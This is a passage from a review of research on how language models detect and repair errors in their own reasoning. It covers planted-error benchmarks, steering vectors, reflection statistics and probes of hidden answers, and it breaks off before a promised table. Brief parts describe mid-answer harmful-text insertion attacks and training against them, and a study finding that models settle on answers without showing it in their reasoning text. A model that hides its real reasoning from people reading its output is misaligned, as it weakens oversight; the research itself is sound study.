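This scheme scores the decision to go back separately from the quality of the new text, which a reward for the final answer alone does not do. Suppose a passage is harmful with probability q and the model always continues well after removing harmful text. Going back then earns an average reward of q − 0.5(1 − q), and leaving the text earns (1 − q) − q, so going back is better when q is above 3/7, or about 43%. This threshold is higher if some of the new text turns out badly.

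Sel and colleagues tested the method against attacks that insert harmful text partway through an answer. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, the attacks succeeded 81% of the time before this training and 3% afterwards. The supervised stage alone had reduced the rate to 5%, so imitation accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The attacks closely resemble the inserted passages in the training examples, which may be why imitation was enough.

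## What happens when a model must continue from a wrong step

A model's own mistakes are hard to study. They are rare on easy problems, someone has to find each one, and on hard problems a model may leave a mistake in place because it lacks the knowledge to correct it. Many researchers therefore plant errors and check whether the model still reaches the right result. This lets them choose where the error occurs, give every model the same error, and use problems that the models can solve.

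### The same error in two positions

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used planted errors to find out whether models that fail to correct themselves lack the necessary knowledge or have it and don't use it. Tsui put each error in two positions. An *internal* error is in the model's own answer, which the model then continues. An *external* error is the same text in the user's message, and the model replies to it in a new turn. A model that gets the right answer only after the external error must have the knowledge it needs. Tsui calls the gap between the two conditions the *self-correction blind spot*:

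blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after internal errors / accuracy after external errors)

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer after 1.9% of internal errors and 65.2% of external errors in GSM8K solutions. Its blind spot, the proportional drop from the external rate to the internal rate, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. The table shows average accuracy for 14 open, non-reasoning models. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the internal error.

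| Errors | Number | Internal | External | Internal, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong one-line answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 286 | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 planted a mistake | 1,313 | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Another model's real mistakes on competition problems | 448 | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averages 64.5%. Few closed models let experimenters prefill an answer, but Tsui tested two that do. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

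Some of the gap may arise because a model can end its turn after an internal error. In Tsui's example, the model's answer reads "The answer is 3", and the model stops there. When the same text is in the user's message, the model has to reply, and a natural way to do that is to solve the problem again. Claude Sonnet 4's results fit this explanation. It recovered from 42.7% of the internal errors on trivial questions, where the answer was already complete, but from 65.5% of those in GSM8K solutions. In the retraction study, Llama3.1-8B likewise took back many more wrong answers when an added "is" kept it from stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of starting a new turn.

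Tsui also compared the hidden states at the last token of the error in the two conditions and used the average difference as a steering vector. Moving Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states toward the external condition raised its accuracy after internal GSM8K errors from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same length left it at 1.9%. At the highest strength, the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error. The vector may therefore represent a change of turn more than who made the error.

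Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. It barely moved the hidden states along the steering vector, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words come before a re-check. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so these results don't show how many right answers the added word would make wrong. Budget forcing, which adds "Wait" whether or not the answer is right, has produced much smaller gains.

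The blind spot also depends on whether the model uses long reasoning. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without it, using the same weights. Averaged over the three sets, the model recovered from 4.5% of internal errors without long reasoning, 79.3% when Tsui added "Wait" in that same mode, and 89.4% with long reasoning. The model evidently had most of its ability to recover even without long reasoning, but almost never used it unless "Wait" was added.

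Tsui traces this to the text used for fine-tuning. In five common datasets for chat models, the median example contains no revision markers, while the medians in two sets of reasoning traces are 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 short reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, although more than 98% of the traces were unrelated to mathematics. Some of this reduction comes from a drop in accuracy after external errors, from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K, but accuracy after internal errors also rose, from 1.9% to 36.3%. Ye and colleagues found that LoRA helped their model very little, possibly because it had never seen a correction, whereas Llama had probably seen many in pretraining.

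### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a deeper cause in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the hidden state h and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one hidden state affects the next, and multiplying these matrices over the whole answer gives a matrix F. The *spectral radius* ρ of F is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When F is applied repeatedly, every disturbance fades if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1.

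Their main theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. Another theorem concerns markers such as "Wait". It states that a marker triggers correction when κ, a measure of how strongly it changes the hidden state, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory's assumptions don't match how these models work. A transformer updates a hidden state step by step across layers, but not across tokens. Each new token starts from its own input vector and receives information about earlier text through attention, so F doesn't describe how an error spreads through an answer.

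The proof also treats an internal error as a disturbance to the hidden state and an external error as ordinary text. In Tsui's benchmark, the two errors are the same text, so the proof assumes the difference it is meant to explain. It further assumes that a model can detect a disturbance that fades but not one that grows. The opposite seems at least as plausible, since a larger disturbance should be easier to detect.

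More basically, the proof of the theorem about markers contradicts itself. It requires ρ + κ(1 + ρ) < 1, which means that κ must be below the threshold, but concludes that κ must be above it. The threshold is also positive only when ρ is below 1, and the main theorem rules out a blind spot in that case. To account for the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu assume that ρ is 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, and they estimate κ for "Wait" at 0.243. But they estimate ρ for two chat models at 1.22 and 1.31. Even if κ for "Wait" exceeded a valid threshold, this would not predict a reduction of 89.3% in particular.

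Their measurements could still be useful. They report a ρ above 1 and a blind spot above 60% in both chat models, and a ρ below 1 and a blind spot below 10% in two reasoning models. However, the two kinds of model differ in many other ways. The figures are also inconsistent. The main results give an average blind spot of 64.5% for these four models, but the rates listed for each model average 36%. Tsui's explanation from training data has better support.

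### Chat models and reasoning models compared

The example of Eliza's overtime comes from an experiment in which Silver and colleagues tested five chat models and two reasoning models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. LLaMA 3.1 405B then changed a detail, such as a decimal point or an arithmetic operation, and the original model continued the solution. In another condition, all the models continued from the same altered openings, which a separate model had written.

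The table shows the share of problems that five of the models solved.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | Own opening, altered | Other model's opening, altered | MATH-500, no error | Own opening, altered | Other model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (chat) | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% | 57.8% | 25.4% | 28.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B (chat) | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% | 75.0% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
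| Qwen 2.5 72B (chat) | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 85.1% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% | 85.5% | 61.6% | 50.8% |
| R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% | 91.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

On MATH-500, the two large chat models come fairly close to QwQ when each model continues from its own opening, and slightly exceed it when all the models continue from the same openings. A model can therefore recover from many planted errors without being trained for long reasoning. R1 does far better than either chat model, but it is about nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from its training.

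QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K falls from 66.4% to 24.0% when it continues from another model's opening. Silver and colleagues read these answers and found that whether QwQ began its usual self-checking depended on the style of the opening. This supports the explanation that revision is partly a learned style of writing, because QwQ can correct many such errors but often doesn't when the preceding text is in a different style. R1's self-checking depends little on the style of the opening.

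*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) confirms that model size matters, using 13 more recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were asked to complete GSM8K solutions that contained a false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Accuracy fell by 50% to 60% in small models and much less in large ones. Changing units partway through a solution, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered accuracy by more than 5% even in mid-sized models, although the change introduced no error.

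### Seven ways to interrupt reasoning

To see how reasoning models handle other disruptions, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the reasoning of nine models. They used 600 maths problems that all nine had solved, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They cut each model's correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes:

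- *Harmless changes:* adding a correct step that a different model had written, or paraphrasing all the reasoning so far.
- *Noise:* inserting random characters into the last step, or replacing it with a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- *Misleading changes:* adding a wrong step, adding a false mathematical fact, or replacing the last step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

Each model then continued every altered text eight times. The researchers counted it as a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models recovered almost every time, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

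Another model labelled which of the next 20 sentences expressed doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% did. The rate rose sharply after noise and misleading changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It also rose a little after a correct step written by a different model. In one case, the model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. The model can express doubt in response to unfamiliar text as well as to errors.

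Paraphrasing instead reduced doubt, to 7.6% of sentences. Accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change, even though the paraphrase introduced no errors, and in seven of the nine models the reasoning became 22% to 62% shorter. The style explanation predicts the fall in doubt, since the paraphrased text had the same content but fewer expressions of doubt. It is less clear that the fall in doubt caused the drop in accuracy, because shorter reasoning could have lowered accuracy in other ways.

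The paraphrases came from a chat model, so they may have affected the nine models the way unfamiliar openings affected QwQ. Another test suggests that the chat style matters more than the change of author. A later version of QwQ continued altered reasoning written by two other reasoning models and recovered in 97% and 98% of cases, compared with 99% when the reasoning was its own.

Recovery also made the reasoning longer. A wrong step added 9% to 32% to its length in eight of the nine models, and a paragraph from Wikipedia added at least 53% in all nine. On the logic problems, writing "Wait" after a wrong step raised the recovery rate by less than one percentage point on average, because the rate was already close to its maximum. Writing "Wait" after the start of unrelated reasoning raised it by 7 to 21 percentage points.

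The models achieved these high recovery rates under favourable conditions. Each model had already solved every problem, and the text before the inserted step came from its own successful solution, so it could often succeed by ignoring that step. A model that goes wrong by itself may have no correct reasoning to return to.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can give the right final answer without correcting its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution and stop right after an arithmetic error. A reasoning model continued from there, and the researchers separately scored the conclusion of its reasoning and the final answer that followed.

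In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. With the planted error 3 + 4 = 6, the model's reasoning ends with her earning $20. The final answer has the correct sum, 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves nine eggs and earnings of $18, but it includes no mention of the different result in the reasoning.

Three models trained on R1's reasoning traces corrected the error only in the final answer in 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, and within their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it in the reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in 20.1%. Phan and colleagues call correction only in the final answer *hidden self-correction*. In the example, though, the final answer openly redoes the sum, and the model just doesn't say that it is correcting an error.

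The researchers tested two simpler explanations for the models' recovery. One was that the models had memorised the answers to GSM8K, in which case they should fail on new problems. But when GPT-5 rewrote the problems with different numbers and settings, the three R1-trained models still recovered in 69% to 72% of cases, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

The other possibility is that the models ignore their reasoning and solve the problem again. To test this, the researchers removed the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The R1-trained models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. When the final answer had to begin "Based on my thinking above", they recovered in 32% to 63%.

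Neither test rules out that the model solves the problem again. The faulty reasoning still contains the numbers 3, 4 and 16, so a model can redo the arithmetic without the question, and it may not follow an instruction to rely on the reasoning. Solving the problem again would also explain another result. When the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the error, the R1-trained models gave the right answer in 67% to 80% of cases, at least as often as when they had reasoned further. The problems are easy enough that a model can solve many of them in the final answer alone.

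### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for an internal signal behind these recoveries. For each of 1,000 GSM8K questions, they compared a run with a planted error, in which the reasoning was wrong but the final answer right, with an ordinary run in which both were right. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each final answer, and then averaged the differences over all the questions:

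v = mean(h with planted error − h without)

They call v the *critique vector*. The logit lens maps it to words such as "Wait" and "however" in the largest model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. Adding it during generation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted GSM8K errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made all four models somewhat better at finding errors in solutions the researchers gave them, although Qwen3-4B sometimes rejected more of the correct ones.

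The vector might represent only the presence of faulty reasoning. To check, the researchers trained a probe to separate successful from failed recoveries, all of which followed a planted error. Its AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.89 and 0.99. But the probe used hidden states from the final answer, after the model had begun to write a right or wrong solution. In a successful recovery, the answer contradicts the reasoning, and in a failed one the answer usually repeats it, so the probe could be detecting that contradiction rather than a signal that caused the recovery.

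The steering results are better evidence that the vector affects behaviour, but they don't show that it represents error detection. A general tendency to disagree with earlier text would also help when that text is always wrong. The gains were small on ordinary problems, where the earlier text is usually correct. On MATH-500, adding the vector changed accuracy by −0.2 to +1.4 points.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

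Hidden self-correction is much rarer when nobody plants an error. On ordinary GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, Phan and colleagues found wrong reasoning followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of cases. In most ordinary cases the reasoning was right and there was nothing to correct, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 55% to 78% for planted errors. Counting only the GSM8K cases with wrong reasoning, the models recovered in about 5% to 11%, which is still far below the rate for planted errors.

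Tsui's results show a similar gap. The table gives the share of errors in the user's message that two chat models recovered from. The last column covers each model's own mistakes and excludes the two hardest sets of problems.

| Model | Errors planted in GSM8K solutions | Another model's real errors | The model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 18.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 57.6% | 12.5% |

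With the hardest problems included, and across other data, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of their own errors. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they knew enough to catch. But some of these corrections may be luck, because any second attempt will solve a few of the problems that the first one got wrong.

The problems also differ in difficulty. Researchers can plant an error in a problem that is easy for the model, while a model's own errors occur mostly in problems that are hard for it. This difference probably explains part of the gap. It is also a reason not to use planted errors to estimate how often models correct their own mistakes in practice, and Tsui warns against treating the 64.5% figure as such an estimate.

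Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, studied how a model recovers from its own failed reasoning. They took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems, cut each attempt at ten points, and had the model continue 16 times from each point. Continuations from early points often succeeded. In the examples they show, the success rate dropped sharply at a later cut point and stayed low after that.

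Adding "Wait", "Hmm" or an instruction such as "Solve with a different way" at the cut made little difference, and an unrelated word like "turtle" did about as well. When the researchers put the same text in a new user message, the model succeeded much more often. The small effect of adding "Wait" at the cut contrasts with the 89.3% reduction in Tsui's benchmark. A reasoning model already writes "wait" often, so one more may add little. Its own errors on competition problems are also harder to fix than planted ones.

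The result also helps to interpret the blind spot Tsui described. Jeon and colleagues left the faulty reasoning in the model's own turn and put only the new text in the user's message. The model could therefore change course even though the error still appeared to be its own, which suggests that starting a new turn matters in itself.

They built a correction system on this finding. A small network selects where to cut an answer that is probably wrong, and the system then adds a new user message, "Resolve this concisely." Average accuracy across four models and six sets of maths problems rose from 37.1% to 55.3%. Some of the gain may come from finishing within the token limit. Before correction, Qwen3-4B scored 32.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% in Phan and colleagues' tests, so many answers may have hit the token limit before they were finished, which a request for concision would help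 prevent.

### Inserting doubt after a model's own errors

Theron also studied models' own errors, but controlled for difficulty by using problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts. The four chat models still reached the right answer in 231 of the 2,017 solutions with an error, or 11%. The true rate may be lower, because the model that located the errors wrongly flagged 3 of 100 correct solutions in a separate check. At that rate, about 60 of the 231 would contain no error.

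As described earlier, writing a stated confidence of 10% instead of 95% at the wrong step made the models succeed more often. With an added instruction to rethink, the best success rate was 38.5%. Theron concludes that models fail because they don't detect errors, not because they can't repair them. But even with doubt inserted at exactly the right step, most attempts failed on problems that the models could sometimes solve, so difficulty with repair seems to be a serious limit too.

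Inserting doubt after a correct step does harm, so doubt helps overall only if it follows wrong steps often enough. If it adds g points after a wrong step and subtracts l points after a correct one, it helps on average only when more than l / (g + l) of the steps it follows are wrong. This threshold is about 50% with the largest gain and largest loss that Theron measured (22.5 and 22.8 points), and 86% with the smallest gain (3.7 points) and the same loss. If errors are rare, a signal like OLMo-3's "wait" would mostly follow correct steps, and the share of wrong steps would be far below both thresholds.

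## Whether spontaneous revisions change the answer

A reasoning model often states an answer, keeps reasoning, and then states the same answer or a different one several more times before it finishes. Comparing these answers shows what the extra reasoning changed, even though in ordinary reasoning nobody plants an error or marks the step where the model went wrong.

Kang and colleagues studied 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems. Another model read each solution line by line and marked every line that stated an answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% to be correct. The researchers treated the text between two successive answers as one reflection, and sorted the reflections by whether the answers before and after were right.

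More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. Averaged over the five sets, each model's final answers were only 1.5 to 3.5 points more accurate than its first answers. Based on each model's average token counts, 15% to 41% of the reasoning came after the first answer.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less effective than it is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B stated an answer 6.9 times per solution on average, so 100 solutions contain about 590 reflections. About 8 of the 100 first answers were wrong. Even if the model had corrected each of them once, corrective reflections would have made up 1.3% of the total.

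A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected, after subtracting the right ones it made wrong. The fourth column of the table gives this net share for Qwen3-8B, calculated from the second and third columns.

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net share of errors repaired | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 94.4% |
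| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 76.9% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 65.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 77.9% |

The model repaired two thirds of its few errors on MATH-500, the easiest set, and almost none on AIME 2024. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 showed the same contrast, repairing 67% of its errors on MATH-500 and 4% on AIME 2024. Reflection therefore seems to repair errors mainly on problems that are easy for the model.

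The last column comes from an experiment on stopping reasoning early. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise sentences that state an answer, and ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This saved 30% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model to predict, from the question alone, whether more reflection might help. If so, they let the reasoning run to the third answer. This reduced the accuracy loss from 3.8 points to 2.9 and the token saving from 30% to 24.5%. A more cautious setting saved 12% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

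Stopping at the first answer gives a different accuracy from that of the first answers themselves, although the two should be about the same. On the two AIME sets, stopping gives an accuracy 3 to 4 points lower, probably because the small model sometimes ends the reasoning at a sentence that isn't really an answer. On MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, it gives an accuracy 2 to 4 points higher. Some first answers counted as wrong on those sets may have been right but incomplete, or in a form that the automatic checker rejected, so some of the apparent repairs may have changed only the answer's form. This is less likely on AIME, where answers are always whole numbers.

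### What the checks correct

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after a first answer to a maths problem. R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, each time by changing just the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues also sorted the steps of each solution into seventeen kinds. Most reflective steps only went over earlier work, and few identified the cause of a problem. In one that did, R1 detected a contradiction: its triangle had an area of 81, but the problem gave part of that triangle an area of 288. It traced the error to its coordinates, which it had taken from the code for a diagram that was not to scale, and started over.

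To see whether deeper reflection would help, the researchers took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the reasoning after that answer and prompted the model, with examples, to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The model corrected 43 of the 62 answers, which suggests that it could fix many of these errors. However, the researchers report no comparison with a plain request to try again, which might also have corrected some of them. Because all 62 answers were wrong, the experiment also doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make a right answer wrong.

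Newer models may check their work more effectively. In MiniMax-M2, correct solutions contained proportionally more self-checking than incorrect ones, which was not the case in the earlier models. But this is a correlation, so the checking may not be why those solutions were correct.

### Why revised solutions look worse

Hard questions lead to both more revisions and more wrong answers. Because of this *selection problem*, solutions with revisions can be less accurate on average even if every revision helps.

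Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On easy questions, it is right 90% of the time without a revision and 95% with one. On hard questions, the rates are 20% and 30%. If it revises its solutions to 10 of the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones, about 39% of the revised solutions are right, compared with 68% of the others. Revision improves accuracy on both kinds of question, but the revised solutions are 29 points less accurate overall because most of them are for hard questions.

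d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) found something similar in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO and collected more than a million solutions from checkpoints during training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way on a grid. GPT-4o labelled the solutions in which a model abandoned one approach for another.

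Such shifts occurred in 6.3% of all solutions. For the smallest model, solutions with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for those without one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are generally harmful, but the results for each task suggest another explanation.

| Task | Solutions with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossword clues | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
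| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which this model almost never solves. The overall gap therefore mostly reflects how common shifts are on a task where the model fails anyway. On crossword clues, solutions with a shift were more accurate than the rest.

Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap on MATH-500 from 18 points to 8. On crossword clues, the advantage fell from 10.5 points to 3.3 and was no longer statistically significant. The remaining gap on MATH-500 may not mean that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to change course in an attempt that is already going badly.

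A further experiment avoids the selection problem by having the model reconsider every answer. The researchers ran each question a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and made about 23% of the right ones wrong, which produced a net gain because more answers were wrong to begin with. Because the cue prompted the reconsideration, the experiment doesn't show that spontaneous shifts help, only that reconsidering can improve a model's accuracy even when its spontaneous shifts appear to lower it.

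### A strict test for "aha moments"

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested whether models have sudden insights during training, as the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's work seemed to suggest. They count an "aha moment" when a model meets three conditions on a problem q at a checkpoint k:

- *Earlier failure:* at every earlier checkpoint, its chance of solving the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
- *Earlier stability:* at every earlier checkpoint, its chance of changing approach on the problem was below δ₂.
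- *Improvement:* at checkpoint k, P(right | shift) − P(right) is greater than δ₃, so solutions with a shift do better than its solutions overall.

The researchers varied the first two thresholds between 0 and 2/8 and counted any improvement, however small. Even so, they found such moments in only 1.79% of samples across tasks and temperatures, and in about 0.1% at a temperature of 0.7. Shifts in general did not become more frequent with training, and solutions with a shift did not become reliably more accurate than those without one at later checkpoints.

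These results count against the idea that sudden insights drove the models' progress. They are weaker evidence about whether revisions are useful, because a model that regularly corrected itself from the start of training would fail the second condition and be counted as having no aha moments. The third condition also compares different solutions, and a model can meet it by luck. The researchers generated eight solutions per problem at each setting. If only one changed approach and only that one was right, accuracy would be 100% among solutions with a shift and 12.5% overall.

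The models also learned little. The smallest improved on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models rarely write "wait" even after reinforcement learning that raises their accuracy far more. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but those results are hard to interpret because they report its shift rate as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. Their figures also imply that R1 solved only about 53% of MATH-500, whereas Silver and colleagues measured 91.9%. A limit on output length or strict answer matching may have affected the results.

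### Many continuations from one point

Comparing the first and final answers within one solution avoids the selection problem because the question stays the same. Adding or banning "wait" in every solution, as in the experiments on budget forcing and banned markers, also avoids it. A more precise method is to generate many continuations from a single point in a solution, with and without a particular sentence.

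Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for 20 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations starting just before it and 100 starting just after it. From the first group, they kept only those whose next sentence had a different meaning from the original. They then measured how much the final answers differed between the two groups:

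importance = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share that do with it. Both groups have the same question and earlier text, so a difference between them cannot be due to the problem's difficulty or an earlier mistake.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, which includes backtracking, had the most influence on the final answer, more than those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. This is good evidence that backtracking can change the final answer, but the measure doesn't distinguish help from harm. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and half of the continuations without the sentence are right. The sentence has an importance of 0.22 whether it raises this share to 80% or lowers it to 20%.

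In one example, the model does correct itself while working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. As it pursues this idea, its chance of reaching the right answer falls. In the thirteenth sentence, it proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model then notices the conflict with its earlier answer, re-checks its calculations, and explains that the first 6 is 0110 in binary, where the leading zero doesn't count.

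The sentence that led to the correction in this solution proposed a second method, about 30 sentences before the model wrote that the two results disagreed. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after that sentence, its accuracy was 0%. Testing for an immediate answer can therefore fail to identify the sentence that made a correction possible. However, Bogdan and colleagues did not examine error correction systematically, and their main results come from only 20 solutions by one model.

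### Revisions as a sign of uncertainty

*Reasoning Theater* provides evidence that revisions are more than a stylistic habit. Its authors studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, on multiple-choice questions. They used three methods to predict, partway through the reasoning, which answer the model would finally give:

- *A probe* read the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving some more weight than others. Its training target was the model's own final answer, right or wrong.
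- *Forced answering* cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option at once.
- *A text monitor*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer that the model had settled on, or wrote "N/A" if there was none yet.

If the probe or forced answering predicts the answer well before the text monitor can, the model has probably settled on it without showing this in its text. This was common on MMLU. In a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the beginning, yet R1 went through all four options three times. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the three methods improved at about the same pace for R1, which suggests the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

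Gemini also marked the steps in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. Such revisions made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. If the revisions were purely a stylistic habit, equally strong on every question, we would not expect this difference.

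A ratio of just over two to one doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that such steps appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The less confident group also includes responses in which the probe's confidence dipped below 90% only briefly and the leading answer never changed. Because the two groups contain different questions, the comparison suggests that R1 revises more when it is uncertain, but not that revising resolves the uncertainty.

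Within individual responses, the timing of revisions relative to shifts in the probe's confidence was inconsistent. The results for R1 were mixed, as described earlier, and GPT-OSS tended to revise before the probe's confidence shifted. The results also changed substantially when the researchers altered the size of the shift or the number of steps they looked at. In some responses, though, the text and the probe's prediction clearly changed together. In one, R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe was about 90% confident in an option that is correct only for Python 2. When R1 identified the difference between the versions, both its reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

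### How revisions can track doubt but seldom repair errors

The link between revision and uncertainty is compatible with the finding that reflections rarely correct an answer. Suppose a model is confident in 400 of its first answers and unsure of 600. It reconsiders 20% of the confident answers (80) and 45% of the unsure ones (270). More than three quarters of these revisions follow an answer the model was unsure of.

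Suppose that 20% of the unsure answers are wrong, so that 54 of the 270 revisions follow an error. If the model repairs one in eight of these, it corrects about 7 answers, or 2% of all 350 revisions, even if none of the confident answers needed correcting. Few of the revisions correct an error because most of the answers that the model doubts are right, and doubting a wrong answer doesn't by itself give the model a better one.

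The two studies also count different things. *Reasoning Theater* counts revisions at every step, while Kang and colleagues count only reflections that come after a complete answer, so they miss any error that a model catches before it gives one. In the binary problem, for instance, if the model had noticed halfway through its first calculation that leading zeros don't count, its first stated answer would have been 19 and their figures would not have included the correction. Some of the most useful backtracking may happen before the first answer, and comparing first and final answers cannot detect it.

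### "Wait" before and after the jump

*Oops, Wait* covers the reasoning before and after a model reaches its answer. The researchers cut solutions off at successive points, had the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In solutions that ended correctly, this probability usually jumped suddenly. The researchers placed the jump where the average probability over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four.

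They then compared two 32-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about one and a half times as often as the DeepSeek model, but the DeepSeek model's uses of the word were about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the correct answer. After the jump, both models wrote "wait" about equally often. s1.1 seems to have learned to write the word from its smaller training set, but not to use it as productively.

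It is less clear whether "wait" causes the jump. The researchers classify each use after locating the jump, so every early "wait" comes before a jump by definition, and they call their analysis correlational. Comparing "wait" with other words that open a paragraph at the same point would show whether it is special. The binary problem also suggests that the model's probability of giving the right answer immediately may not rise until it has finished a calculation, long after the sentence that set it on the right path.

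At the start of a paragraph, the DeepSeek model gave "wait" an average probability of 25.8% in solutions that reached a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that reached a correct one. The selection problem affects this comparison too, because the model may simply have kept trying to solve problems that were too hard for it.

### Better answers found and dropped

In Kang and colleagues' data, most first answers were right, which left little to correct. Errors are far more common in *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 400 rebuses (picture puzzles) in Chinese and English. In one, the letters M and A appear inside a large E. Gemini 3.5 Flash first considered "man-in-the-moon", then read the picture as "M, A in E" and arrived at "Maine".

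The benchmark covers eleven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Accuracy across the eleven ranged from 14% to 57%. The researchers compared the first answer that a model clearly favoured with its final answer. They could identify both in 2,304 of the 4,400 attempts. The table totals the results for all eleven models.

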